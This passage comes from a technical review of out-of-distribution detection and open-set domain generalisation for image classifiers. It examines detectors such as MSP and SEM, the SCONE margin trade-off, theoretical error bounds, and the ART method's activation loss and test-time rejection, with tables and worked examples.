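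In the same study, Yang, Zhou and Liu built a score from the means and standard deviations of the network's first layer, which mostly reflect image style. On the older version of the digits test, this score outperformed the established detectors, with an AUROC above 99 against every unknown dataset. High AUROCs on such tests are therefore poor evidence that a detector recognises new classes.

The group's detector, SEM, is designed to remove the effect of style. It estimates the probability of an image's high-level features and divides this by the probability of its first-layer statistics. This isolates the class content if content and style are statistically independent, which is a strong assumption. SEM raised the AUROC against clothing from 39.7 to 80.2. On the older test, it reached only 77.3 against images of textures, compared with 99.3 for MSP. Removing style also removes a useful clue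 when the unknown objects look different from the known ones.

The same failure occurs in a medical setting. Yang, Zhou and Liu trained a network to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source and added X-rays from two other sources at test time. When MSP was used to accept the chest X-rays and reject CT scans, its AUROC was 11.3, far below the 50 expected by chance. The exact figure may not be reliable because only 375 X-rays came from the new sources.

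*ImageNet-OOD* tests the premises on a larger scale. Its unknown classes were chosen to look as much as possible like the training images, so that a detector could not succeed by noticing a difference in style. The dataset has 31,807 images of 637 classes from the same collection as ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes, with ambiguous cases removed by hand. The paper applies nine detectors to 13 networks, and the table shows the average AUROC for four of the detectors. Every column uses the same unknown images but different known images.

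| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Artistic renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Maximum logit | 80.5 | 52.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.3 | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

All nine detectors score below 50 on renditions and sketches. This is the case of the sketched dog and the photographed wolf, measured over a thousand known classes. The newer detectors do worse on both sets than MSP, the oldest and simplest of the nine.

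A small change to an image can make a known class much harder to tell from unknown ones. In one example, a network classified a photograph of an ostrich correctly with almost 100 per cent confidence, and its confidence was still 98 per cent when the photograph was zoomed in on the bird. ViM, one of the newer detectors, scored the original photograph above 99 per cent of the unknown images, but scored the zoomed version above only 61.6 per cent of them.

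On untrained networks with random weights, the detectors still rated blurred images as unusual and noisy ones as familiar, so part of the signal comes from image texture rather than learned classes. The difference between blur and noise also supports a point in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), that changes of the same general type can carry different risks and need different remedies.

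These numbers come from a harsher test than the leave-one-domain-out protocol, because the unknown images in both studies mostly keep the look of the training data. But when Wang, Zhao and Chen tested coloured MNIST numerals with both known and unknown classes in an unseen domain, ordinary training still reached an AUROC of only 52.3 with the best of four detectors. That is close to chance, though it comes from a single small dataset.

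Second, some of the rejected sketches should be rejected, because the network would have misclassified them. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky counted misclassified sketches among the inputs to reject, the AUROC of MSP rose from 46.4 to 76.8. Low confidence therefore indicates errors fairly well but new classes poorly. For a user who only wants to avoid wrong answers, the conflict is smaller than the first figure suggests. It still matters for generalisation, because a model that rejects a sketched dog has failed to recognise it.

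### What happens when training favours one task

The detectors above work on networks that have already been trained. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) studies how training can address the conflict. Its method, SCONE, uses unlabelled "wild" data from the place where the model will work. These data mix images of known classes, with ordinary or changed appearance, and images of unknown classes. Open-set domain generalisation forbids such data, so the results show what is possible with more information than that setting allows.

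SCONE scores an input by its energy, −log Σₖ exp(lₖ), where lₖ is the logit for class k. The energy is low when at least one logit is high, and SCONE rejects inputs with energy above zero. Its predecessor WOODS trains the network to give as many unlabelled wild images as possible an energy above zero, while keeping the labelled images below zero and correctly classified. This works if all the unusual wild images belong to unknown classes. If some of them are noisy pictures of known objects, training raises their energy too and lowers their logits for the correct class.

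SCONE adds a negative margin η and requires the labelled images to have energy below η, not just below zero. This raises their logits and tends to raise those of similar images. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Added noise is the change in appearance, and house numbers are the unknown class. The threshold for the last column accepts 95 per cent of the ordinary known images.

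| Margin η | Accuracy on noisy known images | Unknown images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None (WOODS) | 52.8 | 2.1 |
| −1 | 55.6 | 2.6 |
| −2 | 58.5 | 3.2 |
| −10 | 84.7 | 10.9 |
| −20 | 84.6 | 19.0 |

Widening the margin to −10 improves accuracy on the noisy images by 32 points but increases the share of accepted unknowns fivefold. Widening it further increases that share again without improving accuracy. The trade-off also appears on 100 ImageNet classes, where SCONE raised accuracy on noisy images from 44.5 to 65.3 per cent and the share of accepted unknowns from 10.5 to 27.1 per cent.

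The study's baselines show that favouring either task can damage the other. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 classified 75.1 per cent of the noisy images correctly, but a method that treated all the wild data as unknown during training classified only 20.7 per cent correctly. Three domain generalisation methods (Mixup, IRM and VREx) improved accuracy on noisy images by two to four points, but they accepted more unknown images than ordinary training did on all three unknown datasets in the main comparison. When the unknown images were house numbers, ordinary training accepted 35.6 per cent of them and Mixup accepted 97.3 per cent.

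One control experiment shows where the conflict comes from. When the wild mixture contained no noisy known images, WOODS classified 76.4 per cent of noisy test images correctly and accepted only 1.2 per cent of unknowns, so learning to reject did not harm generalisation in this case. The harm appeared when the training data contained both noisy known images and unknown ones, with nothing to tell them apart.

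Bai and colleagues also prove a result about the margin for two classes. Suppose every restyled known image lies within a distance δ of a training image of the same class in the space of embeddings. Suppose also that L limits how fast the difference between the two logits can change with distance. If training succeeds perfectly and

η < −log 2 − Lδ/2,

then the model classifies every restyled image correctly and accepts it. The margin forces the two logits of each training image more than Lδ apart. Moving a distance δ can change that gap by less than Lδ, so the same class stays ahead.

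The proof covers accepting known classes but not rejecting unknown ones. In its simplified model, one logit is always the negative of the other, so the energy never exceeds −log 2 and the model accepts every input, including those from unknown classes. The proof also assumes that restyled images lie close to training images, which is more plausible for added noise than for a change from photographs to sketches.

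### Does a better classifier also reject better?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) argue in *Open-Set Recognition* that a classifier which is more accurate on known classes is also better at rejecting unknown ones, which seems to contradict all this. Across standard benchmarks and three training methods, they found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC. On ImageNet, across many kinds of network, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes that resemble known ones and 0.63 for those that do not. Within the ResNet family it was almost perfect.

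The group then used the correlation to improve a simple baseline. They raised its accuracy with longer training, stronger data augmentation and similar techniques, and used the highest logit instead of the highest probability as the score. AUROC rose by an average of 15.6 points over six benchmarks, which made the baseline as good as the best specialised methods.

The theoretical explanation relies on calibration. When a calibrated classifier assigns its answers a probability of 80 per cent, it is right 80 per cent of the time. Cross-entropy training would produce perfect calibration with unlimited data, so a network with a lower test error is probably better calibrated. Its low confidence is then a more reliable sign of a problem, such as an object from an unknown class.

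This does not contradict the trade-off in moving a single network's threshold, because Vaze's correlation is across different networks, and a better network can improve both rates at once. But the calibration argument assumes that the known test images come from the same distribution as the training images, and the experiments do not change the domain.

Evidence suggests that the claim does not hold in its original form in new domains. The networks in *ImageNet-OOD* classify ordinary photographs well, yet they rank sketches of known classes below photographs of unknown classes. The highest logit, the score that Vaze and colleagues recommend, beats MSP by 0.7 points on ordinary photographs but loses to it by 5.4 points on sketches.

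Wang, Zhao and Chen report accuracy on known numerals and AUROC in the unseen domain for nine earlier methods. The correlation between the two, calculated from their results, is only 0.14. It rises to 0.53 when their own method is included, so it depends heavily on a single data point. Accuracy also varied widely between runs.

More recent models show a similar gap. In *The Finer the Better*, Wang and colleagues tested several versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. On PACS, plain CLIP named 95.2 per cent of the known objects correctly and had an H-score of 76.8. A variant called CLIPN was slightly more accurate, at 96.2 per cent, but its H-score was only 45.0. A badly chosen threshold may explain part of this difference, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the AUROC results.

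A narrower version of the claim may still hold, in which the accuracy that matters is accuracy in the new domain. Training that helps a network recognise dogs in sketches should also raise its scores for them, which widens the gap between the scores of known and unknown classes in sketches. The method of Wang, Zhao and Chen is one example. It trains the network to produce the same embedding for an image and a restyled copy, and adds synthetic unknown images. Of the methods they compared, it had both the highest accuracy on known numerals (71.0 per cent) and the highest AUROC (81.9). However, a developer cannot measure accuracy in the new domain in advance.

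### Open-space risk and the error bound

The theory of open-set recognition contains the same conflict. Scheirer and colleagues, who formalised the problem in 2013, called the region far from all training examples "open space". They defined open-space risk as the share of the region labelled "known" that lies in open space:

R(f) = ∫ₒ f(x) dx / ∫ₛ f(x) dx.

Here f(x) is 1 where the model gives a known label and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space, and S is a large region that contains both O and the training examples. An advantage of this definition is that it needs no examples of unknown classes. But it depends on distance from the training data, so a painted dog may lie in open space for a model trained on cartoons. Reducing this risk to zero would then mean rejecting painted dogs.

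In the error bound from *The Finer the Better*, open-space risk depends only on target inputs from unknown classes. For example, if a model learns to recognise dogs from photographs, cartoons and sketches and is then tested on paintings, a painted dog does not add to this risk, however far it lies from the training data.

- **Source error.** If the mixture of sources nearest to the target is 60 per cent photographs and 40 per cent cartoons, and the model's errors on them are 2 and 4 per cent, the weighted source error is 2.8 per cent.
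- **Distances.** The distance between two sets of images depends on how well the best classifier of the chosen type can tell them apart. It usually runs from 0 to 2. If the paintings are 0.3 from the nearest mixture (γ) and the most distant mixtures are 0.3 apart (ρ), the term (γ + ρ)/2 adds 30 points.
- **Ideal joint risk.** This is high if the same features indicate different classes in the target and the nearest mixture. Suppose it adds 3 points.
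- **Unknown objects.** If 10 per cent of the paintings show unknown classes and the model accepts 30 per cent of these, the last term adds another 3 points.

The bound then limits the target error to 38.8 per cent, and most of that comes from the distances. Real changes of style produce larger distances. A network can learn to distinguish photographs from sketches almost perfectly, which puts their distance near 2. The distance term alone is then about 1, or 100 per cent, so the bound does not exclude any error rate. With a single source domain, ρ is zero, but the distance from cartoons to paintings causes the same problem.

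The bound also gives little help in choosing between models. A model that recognises the source images perfectly and rejects everything in any other style has zero source error and zero open-space risk. The other terms are the same for every model, so no model can have a lower bound, even though this one rejects every painting of a dog.

Wang and colleagues argue that their method, SeeCLIP, lowers the source error and the open-space risk, without quantifying either reduction. Lowering an upper limit on the error also does not necessarily lower the error itself.

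The bound also assumes that the source domains share the same known classes and that the target is one fixed distribution, whereas a real system's inputs may change from week to week. It uses true error rates and distances and does not account for the error in estimating them from a limited sample. It covers only the average error, in which unknown objects accepted as known count for little when they are rare.

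### When rejection can be learned at all

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) called detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples of the known classes, comes close to the lowest error its type of model can achieve, whatever unknown inputs it later receives. They proved that no algorithm can do this if the possible distributions are unrestricted. One obstacle is overlap, where the same input could come from a known or an unknown class. They also found narrower conditions under which detection is learnable. These theorems assume that the known test inputs follow the same distribution as the training data, so even the positive results do not cover a change of domain.

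A change of domain can make it impossible to tell a known class from an unknown one using the training data alone. Suppose a model trained on photographs of dogs receives its first ink drawing, which shows a grey animal with pointed ears. If the artist drew a husky, the right answer is "dog", but if the artist drew a wolf, the right answer is "unknown". The training photographs and the drawing are the same in both cases, so the model gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one. More photographs would not help unless they showed how ink drawings render the differences between dogs and wolves.

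Any method that does better must therefore assume something about how styles and classes vary. SEM assumes that a network's first layer captures style independently of class. SCONE's proof assumes that a restyled object stays close to the original in embedding space. Wang, Zhao and Chen assume that a generator can change an image's style without changing its class, and that the unseen domain differs from the training domains only in ways the generator can imitate.

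## Training a classifier to respond to unknown classes

ART assumes that unknown objects tend to fall in sparse parts of the embedding space, away from the clusters of known training images. Its training half, Unknown-aware Gradient Diffusion (UGD), is designed to make "unknown" the classifier's highest output in those parts, using only images of known classes.

### An output that no example rewards

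Adding an "unknown" output to the last layer does not by itself enable a classifier to detect unknown classes, because no training image is labelled "unknown". Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the true class's logit is its predicted probability minus one, and the gradient on every other logit is that output's predicted probability. Each training step therefore raises the true class's logit and lowers all the others, including the "unknown" logit.

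Zhou, Ye and Zhan (2021) note in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* that a classifier trained this way always gives the additional class the lowest probability. It therefore assigns every new object to a known class, just as it would without the additional class.

### The activation loss

UGD adds a second loss that rewards the unknown output on every training image. Write lₜ for the logit of the true class and lᵤ for that of "unknown". The activation loss removes the true class and computes a softmax over the remaining outputs:

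activation loss = −log [exp(lᵤ) / Σₖ≠ₜ exp(lₖ)] = −lᵤ + log Σₖ≠ₜ exp(lₖ).

It is low when "unknown" clearly beats every wrong known class. Let qₖ be the probability of output k in this reduced softmax. Differentiating gives three cases:

- for the unknown logit, the gradient is qᵤ − 1, which is always negative, so each step raises the logit;
- for a wrong known class, it is qₖ, so each step lowers the logit;
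- for the true class, it is zero, because lₜ does not appear in the formula.

Suppose a network with three known classes receives a cartoon dog and produces logits of 4 for dog, 1 for giraffe, 0 for guitar and 0 for unknown. The full softmax gives dog a probability of 0.920 and unknown 0.017. With dog removed from the softmax, giraffe, guitar and unknown have probabilities of 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. The activation loss is the negative log of this new unknown probability, −log 0.212, or 1.55. The gradient with respect to the unknown logit is −0.79 for the activation loss and +0.017 for cross-entropy.

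Chen and colleagues argue that the activation loss does not harm the recognition of known classes because cross-entropy always dominates training. In this example, however, the activation loss has a much larger gradient than cross-entropy, so its zero gradient on the true class's logit is a better explanation. The activation loss can still affect the true class indirectly. Raising the unknown logit lowers the probability of "dog" in the full softmax, and because all the logits depend on the same embedding, changing the network's weights to raise one logit can also move the others.

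The activation loss and cross-entropy are compatible, since both approach zero when the logit for the true class is far above that for "unknown", and the logit for "unknown" is far above the rest. With logits of 10 for dog, 0 for unknown and −10 for the other two classes, each loss is below 0.0001. But "unknown" then has a probability of less than 0.005 per cent, because the activation loss ranks it second without limiting how far its probability can fall below that of the true class. Chen and colleagues found that the activated probability did stay small compared with that of the true class, and that the network still missed many unknown objects, especially hard ones.

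### Temperature and the norm penalty

To narrow the gap, UGD replaces ordinary cross-entropy with a smoothed version:

smoothed cross-entropy = −log [exp(lₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(lₖ/τ)] + 0.05 × ‖l‖.

Dividing all the logits by the temperature τ, a number above 1, flattens the probabilities. The norm ‖l‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared logits. The UGD loss is the sum of the activation loss and the smoothed cross-entropy.

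At a temperature of 2, the probability of "dog" in the example drops from 0.920 to 0.669, and the probability of "unknown" rises from 0.017 to 0.091. The first term of the smoothed loss is 0.40, compared with 0.08 for ordinary cross-entropy. The norm is √17, or 4.12, so the penalty is 0.21. Adding the activation loss of 1.55 brings the total to 2.16.

The network could easily undo the effect of temperature alone. If it doubled its logits, a temperature of 2 would give the old probabilities again. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) saw a ResNet-34's logit norm grow rapidly when they trained it at a high temperature. The penalty discourages such growth. In the example, doubling the logits would lower the first term of the smoothed loss by 0.32 and raise the penalty by 0.21. Doubling them again would lower the first term by only 0.08 and raise the penalty by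 0.41.

The table breaks down the gradient for the cartoon dog at a temperature of 2. A negative value means a training step raises the logit.

| Output | Logit | Ordinary cross-entropy | Cross-entropy at τ = 2 | Norm penalty | Activation loss | UGD total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (true class) | 4 | −0.080 | −0.165 | +0.049 | 0 | −0.117 |
| Giraffe | 1 | +0.046 | +0.075 | +0.012 | +0.576 | +0.663 |
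| Guitar | 0 | +0.017 | +0.045 | 0 | +0.212 | +0.257 |
| Unknown | 0 | +0.017 | +0.045 | 0 | −0.788 | −0.743 |

UGD raises the unknown logit and lowers the giraffe and guitar logits, while the dog logit still rises. The temperature doubles the upward push on the dog logit because it flattens the probabilities, which makes a well-classified image look less certain.

### How a region for unknowns appears

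Chen and colleagues illustrate the losses with a toy experiment. They generated four round Gaussian clusters of points, trained a classifier on three of them and kept the fourth as the unknown class. With ordinary cross-entropy, the additional output did not help separate the fourth cluster. The activation loss created only a small region for "unknown". The full UGD loss enlarged that region, and ART's test-time step then adjusted the boundaries using the unlabelled test points.

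The region where "unknown" has the highest logit can be small. Let a be the true class's logit lead over "unknown" at a training cluster, and b the lead of "unknown" over the other known classes. Assume that a, b and the unknown logit are the same at every cluster. The last layer is linear, so the logits change at a constant rate along a straight line from the dog cluster to the giraffe cluster. Halfway along, the dog and giraffe logits are equal, and the "unknown" logit is higher only if b is greater than a. In that case, it is the highest along the middle part of the line, which is a fraction (b − a)/(a + b) of its length. This is the middle quarter when a is 3 and b is 5. If those values are swapped, the "unknown" logit is not the highest anywhere on the line, although it is second highest at both ends.

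The condition is easier to meet at the common centre of K clusters, where (K − 1)b must exceed a. A network can therefore have a region for unknowns in the middle of all its known classes without having one between each pair.

Ordinary cross-entropy increases a, and the activation loss increases b. The norm penalty limits both, which fits the larger region in the toy experiment. The temperature is harder to justify in this way, because UGD applies it to the cross-entropy but not to the activation loss. If there were three known classes and the logits for one image could move freely, the leads that minimise the UGD loss would be a = 3.3 and b = 3.8 at a temperature of 1, and a = 5.4 and b = 4.0 at a temperature of 2. The higher temperature would remove the region for unknowns between two clusters and leave only the one around the centre of all three. Real networks share their weights across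 images and stop training before they reach this minimum, so the temperature may still help them in other ways.

### The same idea in One Ring-S

ART's activation loss had appeared a year earlier in *One Ring to Bring Them All* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which trained a classifier called One Ring-S with the sum of two cross-entropies. The first is the ordinary cross-entropy over all K + 1 outputs. The second, which is identical to the activation loss, leaves out the true class's output and treats "unknown" as the correct answer among the rest. UGD with a temperature of 1 and no norm penalty is therefore the same as One Ring-S.

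The two groups use the same loss term but justify it differently. Yang and colleagues assume that the class most similar to any known class is an unknown one, so "unknown" should rank second on every training image. Chen and colleagues criticise this as a strong assumption about how known and unknown data are distributed, and describe their own loss as opening a region in sparse parts of the embedding space. But the same term trains the network to produce the same ranking, so ART's training half relies on that assumption just as much.

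Zhou and colleagues had used almost the same term in 2021 in PROSER, a method for open-set recognition without a change of domain. They describe the additional output as a threshold that varies from image to image. A fixed threshold that separates birds and cats from vehicles may fail to separate them from tigers. With the additional output, the model accepts an image only if the image's highest known-class logit exceeds its unknown logit. PROSER adds this output to a classifier that has already learned the known classes, and fine-tunes the classifier. It then shifts the unknown logit by a constant so that the model accepts 95 per cent of known validation images. ART and One Ring-S have no calibration step of this kind.

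Yang and colleagues also tested One Ring-S without a change of domain. The table compares its AUROC with that of an ordinary classifier that uses its highest logit as the score, with both trained using the same improved recipe. In the first two columns, four of a dataset's ten classes are withheld from training and treated as unknown. In the last two, four CIFAR-10 classes are known and 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes are unknown.

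| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR + 10 | CIFAR + 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest logit | 97.1 | 93.6 | 97.9 | 96.5 |
| One Ring-S | 97.3 | 93.7 | 97.8 | 96.2 |

The differences are at most 0.3 points, so activation hardly changes how well the network ranks known inputs above unknown ones. Its practical benefit is that no one has to set a decision threshold, which matters more when the domain changes.

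The decision still depends on the relative weight given to the two losses in training. Yang and colleagues varied this weight on PACS and found that a smaller weight on the ordinary cross-entropy favours recognising unknown classes. They kept the weights equal for simplicity, although tuning them could have improved the results. A developer with only source images could not tune them reliably.

### The norm penalty and LogitNorm

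The norm penalty addresses a problem that *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) analysed for ordinary classifiers. Once a network classifies a training image correctly, multiplying all its logits by a number above 1 leaves the predicted class the same but makes the network more confident, which lowers the cross-entropy. Training therefore keeps increasing the logit norm after accuracy stops improving. The norm also grows for images outside the training classes, so the network becomes overconfident about them too.

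Their remedy, LogitNorm, divides the logits by their norm and by a fixed temperature before computing the cross-entropy. The loss then depends only on the direction of the logit vector. For the cartoon dog, logits of (8, 2, 0, 0) would give the same loss as (4, 1, 0, 0), so scaling up the logits does not reduce the loss. LogitNorm needs a temperature well below 1, because a logit vector of length 1 is too short to produce confident probabilities. With ten classes and a temperature of 1, the loss cannot fall below about 0.80. The default temperature for CIFAR-10 is 0.04.

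Wei and colleagues also tested a penalty on the norm, in the same form as ART's but added to ordinary cross-entropy. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged FPR95 and AUROC over six datasets of unfamiliar images. The last column gives the average logit norm for CIFAR-10 images and SVHN house numbers.

| Training loss | FPR95 | AUROC | Norm, CIFAR-10 / SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 49.5 | 91.6 | 12.80 / 10.91 |
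| Cross-entropy with norm penalty | 57.6 | 73.3 | 1.90 / 1.74 |
| LogitNorm | 15.7 | 96.9 | 1.48 / 0.49 |

The penalty made the norms small for both familiar and unfamiliar images, which made the two no easier to tell apart, and the results were worse than with ordinary training. Wei and colleagues add that networks sometimes failed to converge when the penalty was large enough to be effective. LogitNorm reduced the norm much more for the house numbers than for the familiar images.

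This is a reason for caution about ART's penalty, but it doesn't refute it, because Wei's networks had no unknown output and no activation loss, and the known test images came from the same dataset as the training images. LogitNorm itself does poorly when the domain changes. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, its average H-score over the four datasets is 45.4, compared with 50.3 for the MSP detector and 53.9 for One Ring-S. A poorly placed threshold could explain part of the gap.

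Smoothing may also reduce generalisation. Masarczyk and colleagues compared normally trained networks with versions that started from a low logit norm, which is equivalent to a high temperature. They trained simple classifiers on each layer's output to perform a task on a different dataset, and measured how much accuracy fell between the best layer and the last. For a ResNet-34 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, the loss was 6 per cent with normal training and 52 per cent with a low norm. The low-norm network's logits also varied along fewer independent directions (42 instead of 99), which suggests that it had discarded detail it did not need for its own classes. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) identifies two related kinds of feature collapse in networks trained with LogitNorm. Neither study's results measure the recognition of known objects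 in a new style, but feature collapse could well harm it.

### The ablation

Chen and colleagues removed parts of ART and measured the H-score again.

| Version | PACS | Office-Home | Office-31 | Digits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ART | 52.3 | 64.8 | 78.5 | 44.6 | 60.1 |
| Without activation | 39.9 | 62.5 | 69.0 | 20.0 | 47.9 |
| Without smoothing | 43.4 | 60.0 | 71.5 | 41.3 | 54.1 |
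| Without either | 45.5 | 57.0 | 66.6 | 32.0 | 50.3 |
| Training half alone | 48.1 | 63.7 | 68.2 | 40.9 | 55.2 |
| Training half, no activation | 44.4 | 61.4 | 65.8 | 7.9 | 44.9 |
| Training half, no smoothing | 41.0 | 58.9 | 63.0 | 40.3 | 50.8 |

Activation appears to matter most, since removing it lowers the average by 12.2 points. However, the unknown output is useless without the activation loss, so Chen and colleagues switch to a threshold on the entropy of the probabilities. The drop therefore combines the loss of activation with the effect of this threshold, which may suit the new domain badly.

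Much of the drop also comes from Digits. For the training half alone, activation adds 33.0 points on Digits but 3.7 on PACS, 2.3 on Office-Home and 2.4 on Office-31. A score of 7.9 means that accuracy on either the known or the unknown classes was close to zero, which is typical of a badly placed threshold.

Smoothing helps only when combined with activation. It adds 4.4 points to the training half of the method and 6.0 to the full method. Without activation, smoothing lowers the average from 50.3 to 47.9, with large losses on PACS and Digits. This partly agrees with Wei's result that a norm penalty alone does not help detection. Chen and colleagues do not separate the penalty from the temperature here, so the doubt about the temperature remains.

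The last row allows a check on the comparison with One Ring-S. The version in that row presumably uses ordinary cross-entropy instead of the smoothed kind, since the network still has to learn the known classes. If so, it has the same loss as One Ring-S, yet it averages 50.8, while One Ring-S averages 53.9 in the main comparison. The two agree on Digits (40.3) but differ by 8.3 points on Office-31. The One Ring-S scores for PACS, Office-Home and Office-31 match those Yang and colleagues published, so Chen and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the method.

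UGD leads One Ring-S by 1.3 points, which is less than the 3.1-point difference between two implementations of the same loss. The 4.4-point difference within the ablation is better evidence that smoothing helps.

### Where real unknown objects fall

Both losses can create a region for "unknown", but they use only images of known classes, so nothing in training puts real unknown objects in that region. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give it as the reason for ART's test-time step.

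Because the last layer is linear, the unknown region is a single convex area of the embedding space, bounded by the regions of the known classes. Along a line from the centre of the space through the dog cluster, the dog logit rises relative to the "unknown" logit and keeps rising beyond the cluster. If horses share many features with dogs and have them more strongly, their embeddings could lie beyond the dog cluster, and the network would classify them as dogs with greater confidence than real dogs. The result of the toy experiment also depends on where the experimenters put the fourth cluster.

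There is some evidence that the embeddings of unknown objects tend to lie near the unknown output. Yang and colleagues trained One Ring-S on the artistic images of Office-Home and plotted the embeddings of ten additional classes from the same domain. These did not cluster around any known class and lay near the weight vector of the unknown output. However, the plot used t-SNE, which distorts distances when it flattens embeddings to two dimensions, and the additional classes had the same style as the training images.

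For One Ring-S on PACS, the region's usefulness depended heavily on the source domain. Trained on sketches, the model rejected 86.6 per cent of unknown objects in the other domains but classified only 25.9 per cent of the known ones correctly. Trained on photographs, it rejected only 22.1 per cent of the unknown objects and still classified only 35.7 per cent of the known ones correctly. On Office-Home, it rejected between 68.2 and 69.9 per cent of unknown objects, whichever domain it was trained on.

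On its own, UGD averages 51.6 per cent known accuracy and 63.2 per cent unknown accuracy over ART's four datasets. Like the MSP detector, it has higher known accuracy than an ordinary classifier that rejects extra inputs at random to match its unknown accuracy. UGD's advantage is 7 percentage points on Digits, 12 on PACS, 32 on Office-Home and 31 on Office-31.

Unknown objects therefore fall in the region more often than expected by chance. But the advantage is again small on the two datasets with the largest changes of style, which suggests that known objects in an unfamiliar style can also fall there.

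One approach is to train the classifier on stand-ins for unknown classes. PROSER mixes the features of two images from different known classes at a middle layer and labels the mixture "unknown". On CIFAR-100 with 15 known classes, Zhou and colleagues found that adding an output for unknowns and training on mixtures each improved on an ordinary thresholded network, and that combining them worked best. CODA also uses virtual unknown classes, and other methods generate whole images. Because PROSER's mixtures start between known classes, they mainly strengthen rejection where activation already tends to create a region for unknowns. They help less with unknown classes outside that region, such as horses whose embeddings lie beyond those of dogs, a known class.

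## Rejecting unknown inputs at test time

The second half of ART, Test-time Unknown Rejection (TUR), corrects the trained classifier's predictions one image at a time, without changing the network's weights or using a rejection threshold.

### One image at a time

Before deployment, the developer scales the embedding of every source image to length 1, stores it, and averages the embeddings of each class. These averages are the source prototypes, which never change. During use, the system also keeps one target prototype per known class, built from images of the new domain. Chen and colleagues define these steps for each new image:

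1. The network computes the embedding z, and the system finds the K stored source embeddings nearest to it.
2. The system averages these neighbours to get their centroid.
3. It finds the source prototype and the target prototype closest to the centroid. Closeness here means cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.
4. If both prototypes belong to the same class, the system predicts that class and replaces its target prototype with 0.3 × z + 0.7 × the old prototype.
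5. If they belong to different classes, the system turns to a memory bank with one entry for each known class and one for "unknown". Each entry starts with the classifier's weight vector for that output. The system adds z to the entry that matches the trained classifier's own prediction, averages each entry, and predicts the class whose average is closest to the centroid.

Only the directions of the vectors matter, so a two-dimensional example can describe each vector by its angle. Suppose a model trained on cartoons to recognise two classes, dog and giraffe, has already processed some paintings.

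| | Dog | Giraffe | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source prototype | 10° | 80° | none |
| Target prototype | 25° | 75° | none |
| Average in the memory bank | 20° | 78° | 50° |

A painting of a dog has an embedding at 35°. Its three nearest cartoons are dogs at 14°, 18° and 22°, so their centroid is at 18°. The dog prototype is the closest in both sets, so the system classifies the painting as a dog and moves the target prototype for dogs from 25° to 28°.

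The next input is a painted horse at 48°. Its nearest cartoons are a dog at 22° and giraffes at 58° and 62°, so the centroid is at about 48°. The closest source prototype is the giraffe, but the closest target prototype is the dog. These are different classes, so the system uses the memory bank to decide. The bank's "unknown" average is only about 2° from the centroid, so the system rejects the horse.

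A second horse looks more like a dog and has an embedding at 5°. The system accepts it as a dog because all its neighbours are cartoon dogs and both prototypes are dogs. Step 4 does not use the "unknown" entry, so this happens even if the trained classifier would have rejected the horse. The mistake also pulls the target prototype for dogs towards the horse.

TUR can reject an image only when the two sets of prototypes disagree. In the example, after the first update, this happens only for centroids between 45° and 51.5°. If the target prototypes had exactly the same directions as the source prototypes, they would always agree and TUR would never reject an image. Rejection depends on where the two sets of prototypes divide the embedding space differently, rather than on how far an image is from all known classes, and some of these regions may contain no unknown objects.

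### Gaps in the description

The target prototypes start empty, and Chen and colleagues do not explain how they are first filled. A target prototype changes only after it agrees with a source prototype, so it must already exist. If the system treated a missing prototype as a disagreement, no target prototype would form and the memory bank would decide every case. If the system instead started with copies of the source prototypes, it would always accept the first image as a known class.

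The last comparison is also unclear. The introduction to ART describes it as comparing the input with the prototypes in the memory bank, but the formula uses the centroid of the source neighbours instead of the input. This centroid is an average of known-class training images, so it can lie near a known class even when the test image does not. That makes the method less likely to label the image "unknown".

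Chen and colleagues also do not give the number of neighbours, K. The conference version has the same formulas as the preprint, so it leaves all of these points unresolved, and anyone who wants to reproduce the results has to guess.

### ART's classification results

The table shows averages over PACS, Office-Home, Office-31 and Digits. DICE is an out-of-distribution detector. OSBP, by Saito and colleagues, is an adaptation method that trains on unlabelled target images.

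| Method | Known accuracy | Unknown accuracy | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.2 | 22.7 | 32.3 |
| One Ring-S | 50.3 | 61.7 | 53.9 |
| DICE | 53.3 | 55.2 | 54.0 |
| OSBP | 49.8 | 67.8 | 54.5 |
| ART, training half only | 51.6 | 63.2 | 55.2 |
| Full ART | 56.1 | 67.6 | 60.1 |

Compared with ordinary training, ART is 9.1 points less accurate on known classes and 44.9 points more accurate on unknown ones. On 1,000 inputs of which 100 belong to unknown classes, it would mishandle 82 more known inputs and accept 45 fewer unknown ones. With this mix of inputs, ART is the better choice if accepting an unknown input does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as mishandling a known one.

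ART also outperforms OSBP, which should have an advantage because it has access to target images. OSBP dates from 2018 and probably uses these images poorly.

On PACS, ART and One Ring-S have the same known accuracy, 43.7 per cent, but ART rejects 65.9 per cent of unknown objects and One Ring-S rejects 49.4 per cent. Their published H-scores are 52.3 and 41.5. H-scores calculated from the average accuracies are closer, at 52.6 and 46.4. The published figures instead average the H-scores of separate experiments, which lowers the score of One Ring-S because its results are uneven across source domains.

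The next table isolates the effect of TUR. Each cell gives known and unknown accuracy.

| Dataset | Training half only | With TUR | Change in H-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 47.0 / 51.3 | 43.7 / 65.9 | +4.2 |
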